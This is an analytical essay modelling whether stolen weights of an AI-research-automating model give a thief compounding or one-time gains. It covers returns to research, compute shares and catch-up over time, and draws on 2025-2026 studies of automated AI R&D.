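# Whether Stolen AI Research Automation Compounds

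## What a stolen research model gives a thief

A trained AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months until the model can write, reason or program. The weights are enough to run the model on any suitable hardware, so anyone who copies the file has the same model as the company that paid to train it. Below, "the thief" is whoever takes the model and "the victim" is the developer that owns it.

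Stolen technology usually becomes outdated, because the thief's copy stays the same while the victim builds something better. This may be less true of a research-automating model, which can do all or much of the work of AI researchers, because the thief can use it to develop its successor. "Full automation" means that a model can do all of that work.

The theft discussed here is hypothetical. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recommend isolated networks for some work with automated research systems, partly to keep the weights from getting out. They name no case of stolen frontier weights. The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief has no reason to announce a success and a victim may not notice the loss or may prefer to keep quiet about it.

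### What the file holds and what it leaves out

A stolen research model first gives the thief labour. A model works by generating tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word, so the work it can do in a day is limited by how many tokens its owner's hardware can generate. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

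That estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost no more to run than today's, and it leaves open whether 20 million researchers could all find useful work. The more basic problem for a thief is that the estimate is based on OpenAI's computing hardware, or compute, which does not come with the stolen file. By the same arithmetic, a thief with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute would get about 200,000 researchers. That is still a huge staff, but OpenAI's would be a hundred times larger.

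The weights also leave out most of what the victim knows about making models, including the training algorithms, the methods for choosing and generating data, the code, and the experience of what has already failed. A thief can run the model without learning any of it. In November 2026, Anthropic withheld information about its research because it thought rivals could use it, even without a copy of a model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

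A thief also needs the research operation around the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes research as a chain of steps: people design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and merge the winning ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. A thief that already runs an AI laboratory has its own version of this chain, though perhaps a worse one than the victim's. Without a laboratory, a thief has many capable copies of the model but lacks the tests, infrastructure and training runs they need to do research.

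### The feedback loop

AI improves through more or better hardware and through better software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, counts any improvement other than more compute as software, including training algorithms, synthetic data, further tuning after the main training run, and better use of compute while the model is running. A developer's software level is how much AI capability it gets from a fixed amount of compute. If that level doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many equally good AI researchers or train a better one.

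Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. This loop does not require manufacturing more chips. If AI-driven improvements in software make progress accelerate while compute stays fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

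The loop's generation time is how long it takes to develop a model's improved successor and put it to work. Forethought estimates the main delay at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, although tuning an existing model is much quicker.

Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction:

- Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- Experiments need compute and training needs data.
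- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
- Long training runs limit the pace however clever the researchers are.

The victim faces all of these limits too. But a thief short of hardware will reach the limit on experiments sooner, because chips running the stolen model can't be used to test the ideas it produces.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Much depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. If AI does all the research, each doubling of the software level also doubles the workforce.

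If *r* is 1, the next doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last one, but there are now twice as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work. The doubled workforce finishes in about 70% of the time, and the doubling after that is faster again. If *r* is one half, the next doubling takes four times as much work, so even with twice the researchers it takes twice as long, and progress continues but keeps slowing down.

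Most estimates from past AI progress put *r* somewhat above 1, but their ranges are wide enough to include values below 1. Chan and colleagues add that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware. Since *r* describes research in a field rather than at one company, a thief and a victim with equally complete automation should have roughly the same *r*. Their compute, know-how and starting points can still differ a great deal.

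### Level effects and growth effects

A theft can help the thief in two ways. A level effect is a one-time rise in the thief's capabilities, with no lasting change in how fast they improve. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate of improvement.

Suppose a developer's AI capability is 1 on some scale and doubles every year, and the developer steals a model with a capability of 8. With a level effect, its capability keeps doubling every year from 8, whereas with a growth effect it doubles every six months.

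| | At the theft | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Level effect | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Growth effect | 8 | 32 | 128 |

With the level effect, the thief is always 8 times better off than it would have been without the theft, and this advantage stays worth three years of its own progress. With the growth effect, the advantage grows from 8 times to 16 times to 32 times.

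A level effect can be hard to tell apart from compounding early on. When *r* is below 1, a stolen research-automating model can speed up the thief's progress until ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. The pace then falls back towards what the thief's hardware and staff would have supported without the model. This is still a level effect, though a larger one than the copied model would have given by itself. A few months of rapid progress after a theft would therefore not show whether the gains compound.

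### Falling behind the victim

The table compares the thief with itself. Comparing the thief with the victim takes two more measures, which can move in opposite directions. The lag is the number of months since the victim was at the thief's current level. The capability gap is the ratio of the victim's software level to the thief's at the same moment.

A thief can fall further behind in capability even as its lag in time shrinks. Suppose the victim doubles its software level every twelve months and the thief is twelve months behind, so the victim's level is twice the thief's. Later the victim speeds up to doubling every three months, and the thief closes to within six months. The lag has halved, but the victim's level is now four times the thief's because it doubled twice in those six months.

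If a thief only runs its copy, its lag grows by a month every month. The resulting gap in capability depends on the victim's rate of progress, which has been rising. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR found Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it had from October 2023 to October 2025. By that measure, a copy of Anthropic's best model from October 2025 would have fallen as far behind in one year as a copy from October 2023 would have in two.

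### How much AI research was automatic by late 2026

A model stolen at the end of 2026 would do a large part of AI research but not all of it. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In August, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

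Programming is further along. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI is fairly open that running time is a poor measure of research done. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have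 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The models' main weakness is deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced. Anthropic tested judgement more directly by asking models for a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. In a control test of 127 moments where the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. In a November 2026 test listed in its *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

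METR's assessment is the newest evidence and, unlike these figures, measures how much faster the models themselves improve. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from every developer, so the factor of two is far from certain. METR saw no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. It also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Chan and Huamani report that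 Anthropic's researchers saw signs this could change soon. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A thief should not expect the same doubling. METR measured Claude inside Anthropic, with Anthropic's hardware, data and unpublished methods, and with experienced people choosing the problems, whereas the stolen file contains only Claude. How much of the speed-up the thief would get depends on what else it has or can steal, whether it can train a successor, and how fast the victim is improving by then. Each of these factors affects whether the theft keeps the thief improving faster or gives it a single boost that loses value as the victim advances.

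## A thief with a complete copy of the victim's research system

In the simplest case, the victim's model fully automates research, and the thief copies everything that can be copied, both the weights and the know-how behind them. The thief's software is then as good as the victim's on the day of the theft. The thief does not get the victim's hardware, and we assume for now that the thief does not learn of the victim's later discoveries.

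No developer had such a system in late 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. By the paper's rough calculation, the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it has been rising lately.

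In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson present a toy model of fully automated AI research, in which identical AI researchers do nothing but write papers. At first the hardware can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same hardware.

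If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows toward a halt. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Taken literally, the second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.

In the toy model, a thief with the same software and a tenth of the hardware runs a tenth as many researchers at every stage, so each doubling takes it ten times as long, whether progress slows down or accelerates. The model overstates the thief's disadvantage because it assumes that ten times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast.

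### The equation

Most models of the loop start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 account of how research produces growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a version for fully automated AI research:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the software level, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- C is the compute that runs AI researchers. CA is the amount of research labour, since doubling either the hardware or the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers.
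- δ (delta) is a constant that stands for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add when they all work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

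Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

More compute raises the growth rate at every software level. Growth speeds up over time if the exponent λ − β is positive and slows down if it is negative.

This is the same test as asking whether *r*, the returns to research, is above or below 1, because *r* = λ/β. To see why, suppose that a workforce of size L grows steadily. The growth rate of software is then δ L^λ A^(−β), and it stays constant only if A^β rises in step with L^λ. Each doubling of L therefore comes with λ/β doublings of A. Under steady growth, cumulative research effort doubles as often as the workforce does, so λ/β is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. (Ord uses the letter *r* for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

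The value of λ also affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With *r* at 2, that factor is 0.71 if λ is 1 and 0.81 if λ is 0.6.

When *r* is above 1, the equation gives an infinite software level at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies when that date would fall, notes that Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. The equation can still describe a long stretch of progress before then, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a disease.

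A more serious weakness is that the equation treats labour as the only input that can limit research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a condition for an explosion that becomes much harder to meet if AI researchers are a poor substitute for the compute needed to run experiments.

### What a head start becomes

None of these papers covers theft. The results on theft below are original derivations from the papers' equation, and they hold only as far as the equation does.

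If a thief has already automated all of its research, stealing a better system moves it to a later point on the path it was already following, and it continues from there. This is because, with compute constant, the thief's software level is the only variable that affects its growth rate, whether it developed the software or stole it.

If the thief would have needed twelve months to reach the stolen level by itself, the theft puts it twelve months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It is still exactly twelve months ahead ten years later, whatever the value of *r*.

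The capability those months add does depend on *r*. In the table, the thief starts with a software level of 1, its next doubling would have taken six months, and it steals software with a level of 4. The figures show how many times better the thief's software is than it would have been without the theft. They use a λ of 0.6, the central estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

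| Returns to research | Head start | At the theft | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.75 | 12.9 months | 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 11.2 months | 4 | 7.2 | 33 |

With *r* at 0.75, progress slows with or without the theft, so a thirteen-month head start amounts to less and less progress. After ten years the ratio has fallen to about 1.5, and it keeps falling towards 1. With *r* at 1, the theft has a pure level effect, and the thief permanently remains four times better off than it would have been without the theft.

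With *r* at 1.5, the theft has a growth effect, but the stolen system compounds only because the thief's own research was already compounding. The theft moves the thief further along an accelerating path, so at every later date its software improves faster than it would have without the theft. The equation gives an infinite software level, and so stops being usable, 35 months after the theft instead of 46.

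The theft can still do harm if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. A thief with as much compute as the victim would get the same gain.

### A thief that had no automated research before

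A thief whose research depends on people gains more than a head start. Without the theft, it relies on H human researchers, and its software level A grows at a rate of δ H^λ A^(−β). Better software doesn't add researchers, so each doubling of A slows this growth unless the thief keeps hiring.

After the theft, the thief's research labour is CA, which grows whenever the software improves. The theft therefore changes the thief's growth equation as well as its starting point. At the same software level, the thief now improves its software (CA/H)^λ times as fast as it would have with people alone.

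Based on an estimate by Chan and colleagues, a thief with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of about 200,000 researchers. If the thief previously employed 1,000 people, its research labour would grow 200-fold. With λ at 0.6, its progress would speed up by a factor of 24. That is probably too high, because the theft brings no extra compute for experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight in research, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the factor is about 5.

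This growth effect lasts until the thief would have automated research without stealing anything. Suppose that would have taken three years, and that the stolen system is only just good enough for full automation. Without the theft, the thief would reach the same starting point three years later and follow the same growth equation from there. The theft therefore keeps the thief a constant three years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

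If *r* is 1 and software doubles every six months, it doubles six times in three years, so the thief ends up permanently 64 times better off. If *r* is 0.75 and the first doubling takes six months, the thief is about 24 times better off after three years, but that advantage then shrinks.

A thief gains most, compared with where it would have been without the theft, if it was furthest from automating research. A rival that was three weeks away gains three weeks, while an organisation that would never have automated research keeps the growth effect indefinitely, provided it has enough hardware and a working laboratory.

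### The thief against the victim

A thief can gain a lot from the theft and still fall behind the victim. A complete copy gives the thief the same A as the victim and, because it includes the know-how, the same δ, so the two developers differ only in compute.

Let the thief have a share c of the victim's compute. At any software level A, its growth rate is:

δ (cC)^λ A^(λ−β)

This is c^λ times the victim's growth rate at the same level. The thief therefore takes c^(−λ) times as long to get between any two software levels. This factor doesn't depend on β or *r*, so it is the same whether progress is accelerating or fading.

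If λ is 0.6, a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute would take 10^0.6, or about 4, times as long to make the same progress, so 6 months of the victim's work would take the thief about 24 months. A thief with 30% of the victim's compute would take about twice as long as the victim. A thief with twice the victim's compute would need about 4 months and would overtake the victim.

The result still holds when research needs compute for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden treat these as two separate inputs, with exponents that add up to 1. A thief with a tenth of the hardware for both therefore has a tenth of the combined input, and the factor is still c^(−λ). The factor would change if the thief could use its compute much better than the victim does, or if experiments had a minimum size too large for the thief's hardware.

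The factor of 4 is uncertain because nobody has measured λ well. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for their figure of 0.6. Their simulations use a range that corresponds to λ between 0.3 and 1.2 if labour and experiments keep equal weight. Over that range, a thief with a tenth of the compute takes between 2 and 16 times as long.

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper averages estimates from three areas of AI research and gets a λ of 1.40. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. With a λ of 1.40, a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute would take about 25 times as long as the victim, so the victim's six months would become more than twelve years. Ord's version of the equation doesn't allow a λ above 1, so the same thief would take at most 10 times as long.

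With c at 0.1 and λ at 0.6, the thief's software after a year is where the victim's was after three months, so the thief is nine months behind. After two years it is eighteen months behind. The lag doesn't depend on *r* either, but the capability gap does. In the next table, both developers start from the same software, and the victim's first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | In the long run |
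|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.75 | 2.6 times | 5.1 times | Rises towards 1,000 times |
| *r* = 1 | 2.8 times | 8.0 times | Grows without limit |
| *r* = 1.5 | 3.2 times | 19 times | Grows until the equation fails |

When *r* = 0.75, the gap widens towards its long-run figure even though progress is slowing for both the thief and the victim, because the victim is always further along the same path and the thief gets through it at a quarter of the speed. For any *r* below 1, the gap rises towards c^(−*r*/(1−*r*)). For a thief with a tenth of the compute, this limit is 1,000 if *r* is 0.75 and 10 if *r* is 0.5. In both cases, most of the gap takes many years to open.

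Suppose instead that the thief has as much compute as the victim but needs three months to get the copy working. It then stays three months behind. If the first doubling again takes six months, the victim is about 1.4 times ahead when the thief starts. Three years after the theft, the victim is 1.2 times ahead if *r* is 0.75 and 3.6 times ahead if *r* is 1.5.

Ord warns that the feedback loop would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that an intelligence explosion could quickly turn a lead into a big difference in capability, but doubts that it would give the leader a decisive advantage. It also points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could eliminate much of a leader's lead. Anything the thief continues to learn from the victim would shrink the gaps in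 the table.

Revenue could also widen the gap between the victim and the thief. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop alongside the research loop, in which better AI brings in money that pays for more chips. The victim can sell its models openly. A thief that has to hide what it took may find that harder, and its share of the compute would then fall over time.

The equation also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The objection hardly matters on the day of the theft, when both sides run the same model, but it matters more once the victim has a better one. If no number of weaker researchers can replace a few brilliant ones, the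 thief is then further behind than the table suggests.

### How fast the loop might run

The six-month doubling in these examples is only illustrative. Davidson and Houlden simulated how fast progress might really be after full automation. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold, while compute stays constant.

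Three uncertain quantities drive most of their results:

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (*r*) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because extra researchers get in one another's way and compete for the same experiments. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such a system would accelerate AI progress, and their answers imply that software would improve about 10 times as fast as it does now. When the survey asked about each source of the gain separately, the result was 28 times. The simulation's equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

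The simulations repeatedly draw values from these ranges and calculate how much progress follows. In 57% of them, the developer makes at least three years of progress, measured at the recent pace, within one year, and in 41% it does so within four months. The developer makes at least ten years of progress within one year in 18% of the simulations and within four months in 12%. Recent progress comes from both hardware and software, but the simulated progress comes from software alone. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting more than the first digit of its results.

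These odds are for a leading developer, but the result on compute lets us convert them for a thief. With λ at 0.6, a thief with about a sixth of the victim's compute takes three times as long to reach any software level, so it does in a year what the victim does in four months. Its chance of making three years of progress in its first year is therefore about 40%, compared with nearly 60% for the victim. For ten years of progress in the first year, the chances are roughly 10% for the thief and 20% for the victim.

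This conversion is rough because it holds the returns to extra researchers fixed, while the simulations vary them. It also assumes the thief lacks only compute. Still, having one sixth of the hardware is a smaller disadvantage than one might expect. Most of the uncertainty is about the initial speed-up, the limits of software and *r*, which are the same for the thief and the victim.

### Catching up at the limits of software

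Eth and Davidson expect *r* to keep falling as software approaches the limits of what fixed hardware allows, and to reach zero at those limits, where further research could not improve the software. The victim would get close to the limits first and slow down. The thief would then catch up without learning anything more from the victim.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative part of the simulation. Davidson and Houlden guess that training a fully automated AI researcher would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a person uses while growing up and learning the job. They then estimate that human learning is 10,000 to 10 billion times less efficient than the best possible method.

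Davidson and Houlden have several reasons for putting the limits so far above the brain. People don't live long enough to take in as much data as a brain of that size could use, and they spend little of their lives studying any one subject. The brain also has to work with slow signals and can only adjust its connections locally. Davidson and Houlden admit that turning these points into numbers involves a fair amount of guesswork.

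Eth and Davidson reach a similar view with a simpler argument. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, so we have no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above human ability.

Some parts of AI software may reach their limits much sooner than the whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, their efficiency can at most double. By contrast, the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on a basic measure of performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A thief would catch up first in the areas with the least room left for improvement.

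A limit on how good software can get doesn't change how much longer the thief takes. How hard research is depends on how good the software already is, so a thief with a tenth of the compute still needs about four times as long to reach any level. But the limit does restrict how far the victim can get in the meantime. If the victim gets halfway to the limit in two years, the thief reaches the same level in about eight. By then the victim's software can be at most twice as good as the thief's.

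With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the limit is 44 doublings above the starting point, and the victim's first doubling takes about eleven days. Progress accelerates for about eight doublings, until *r* drops below 1, and then slows down. In this calculation, the thief has a tenth of the victim's compute, and λ is 0.6.

| Time since the theft | Victim's doublings | Thief's doublings | Difference |
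|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 years | 34 | 26 | 8 |
| 10 years | 36 | 32 | 4 |

The gap is widest about a year after the theft, when the victim's software is more than 100,000 times better than the thief's. After ten years, it is less than 20 times better. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on a guess about the limit, but for most combinations in which *r* starts above 1, the gap would still open quickly and close slowly.

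Meanwhile, the thief's lag keeps growing. The thief is three years behind after four years and seven and a half years behind after ten, although each year of lag now represents much less progress. Even with equal software, the thief would be less powerful than the victim, because with a tenth of the compute it could run only a tenth as many AI systems, and the victim would have had years to use its better systems first.

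## What past AI progress says about the returns to research

Whether a thief's gains compound depends mainly on whether *r*, the returns to research, is above or below 1. The calculations so far have used values from 0.75 to 1.5, and past AI progress is consistent with all of them.

Economists estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human research effort behind it grew. The estimate applies to AI systems doing research only if they meet diminishing returns in the same way people do.

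### From head counts to returns

Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of computer vision software, which interprets images, doubled every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in the field, which its figures imply doubled about every 13 months. In 39 months, effort doubled three times and efficiency doubled 4.3 times. Dividing 4.3 by 3 gives an *r* of about 1.4.

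This shortcut works only if both quantities grow steadily. It fails for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. Its developers estimate how many rating points each change adds, and doubling the computer's speed adds about 100 points. Epoch measured research effort by the number of test runs per day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an *r* of 2.4. But progress was uneven, with a big jump in 2020 when the program began using a small neural network to judge positions. When Epoch fitted the growth equation to all 255 measurements and allowed for such jumps, *r* was only 0.83.

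Epoch's estimates for all five kinds of software are below. The ranges are 90% intervals, and the one for chess is calculated from the estimate's standard error.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
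| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts most weight on chess, where the data are best. For every other field, Epoch had only one figure for progress, an average rate over several years. It used that figure to narrow a deliberately vague starting assumption, under which *r* could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 37, so the results for those fields depend partly on that assumption. Estimates of *r* for the US economy as a whole are about 0.25 to 0.32, so software research seems to have unusually high returns even if its *r* is below 1.

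The same work helps explain why nobody knows λ, which determines how much longer a thief with less compute would take. If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, only the ratio λ/β, which is *r*, can be estimated from the data. Epoch's central value of λ for computer vision is 1.41, but the interval runs from 0.3 to 6. The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper gives a λ of 1.40, but this is an average of estimates with the same weakness, so it can't reliably predict how far a thief with little compute would fall behind. In chess, testing and progress moved less closely together, so Epoch could estimate λ separately and got 0.39. With that value, a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute would take about 2.5 times as long as the victim, rather than 4 times.

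### Estimates for AI research

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

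Chan and colleagues work out what would happen if such values lasted and nothing else held research back. They assume the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after roughly a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

Cunningham and colleagues use a broader measure of research effort that includes researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff and experiment compute at the leading companies have each roughly tripled every year. Algorithms have also become about three times as efficient every year, so *r* comes out at about 1.

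The tripling of efficiency is the less certain of these figures. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort triples every year, the low estimate implies an *r* of 0.4 and the high one an *r* of 2.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns for efficiency and capability separately and gets 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

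Faced with this spread, Davidson and Houlden simply assume a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

### What the measurements miss

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort, partly because ideas cross between fields. Today's language models, for example, use residual connections, which came from computer vision. Suppose software doubled four times while the number of authors in its field doubled three times, giving an *r* of 1.3. The true *r* would be 2 if total effort, including useful work in other fields, doubled only twice, and lower than 1.3 if the outside effort grew faster than the field itself.

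Estimates of *r* for AI also measure progress by the efficiency of training, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently the models run. Chan and colleagues point out that most of these estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true *r* could be higher.

For language models, the usual figure for progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the analysis underestimates algorithmic progress, because some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to data. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the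 analysis overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on how developers chose their data.

The 2024 analysis also found much less benefit from extra data than controlled experiments have. In a first rough calculation based on this difference, Whitfill finds that algorithmic progress could be overstated by a factor of nine. Such an error would carry over directly to *r*, though Whitfill warns that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

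Finally, AI systems doing research may run out of good ideas sooner than people. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The experiment covered a single task, and later models may do better, but it gives reason to doubt that an *r* estimated from human research applies to a stolen model.

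### When growth in compute looks like growth in ideas

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias the estimates of *r* upwards.

The measured *r* can be roughly corrected for fixed experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of training models. If labour therefore has a weight of one third in research, doubling the AI workforce while experiment compute stays fixed raises total research effort by only 26%. The relevant *r* is then a third of the measured one, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6. If labour and experiments have equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the estimates fall to between 0.6 and just under 1.

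This correction is too large if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, or if AI researchers learn to do more with small experiments. Evidence on how well labour can replace experiments is inconclusive. Still, when compute is fixed, *r* seems at least as likely to be below 1 as above it, for both the victim and the thief.

The benefit of an idea can also depend on how much compute a developer has. The 2024 analysis estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without some of the main innovations of the past decade. In these small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding estimates from other papers for innovations they hadn't tested.

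They trace most of the difference to two changes that help more as training runs get larger:

- Developers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text in sequence, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At the scale of 2023 training runs, this made training about 352 times more efficient.
- Developers found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. This added a factor of 3.7.

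The other innovations they could account for contributed a factor of about 2.6, bringing the total gain at that scale to a factor of around 3,360. The two changes make up 88% of that gain when it is counted in doublings. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with only about 20% of the gains it measured.

The 2023 figures are extrapolated from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The experiments also didn't test improvements in training data or anything after 2023. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the most important slope in their extrapolation by 25% either way.

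These results would considerably lower *r* for anyone limited to small training runs. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14 doublings, while a 100-fold gain is fewer than 7. If research effort grew by the same amount in both cases, *r* at small scale would be less than half of what the 22,000-fold gain implies, so an estimate of 1.9 would drop below 0.9.

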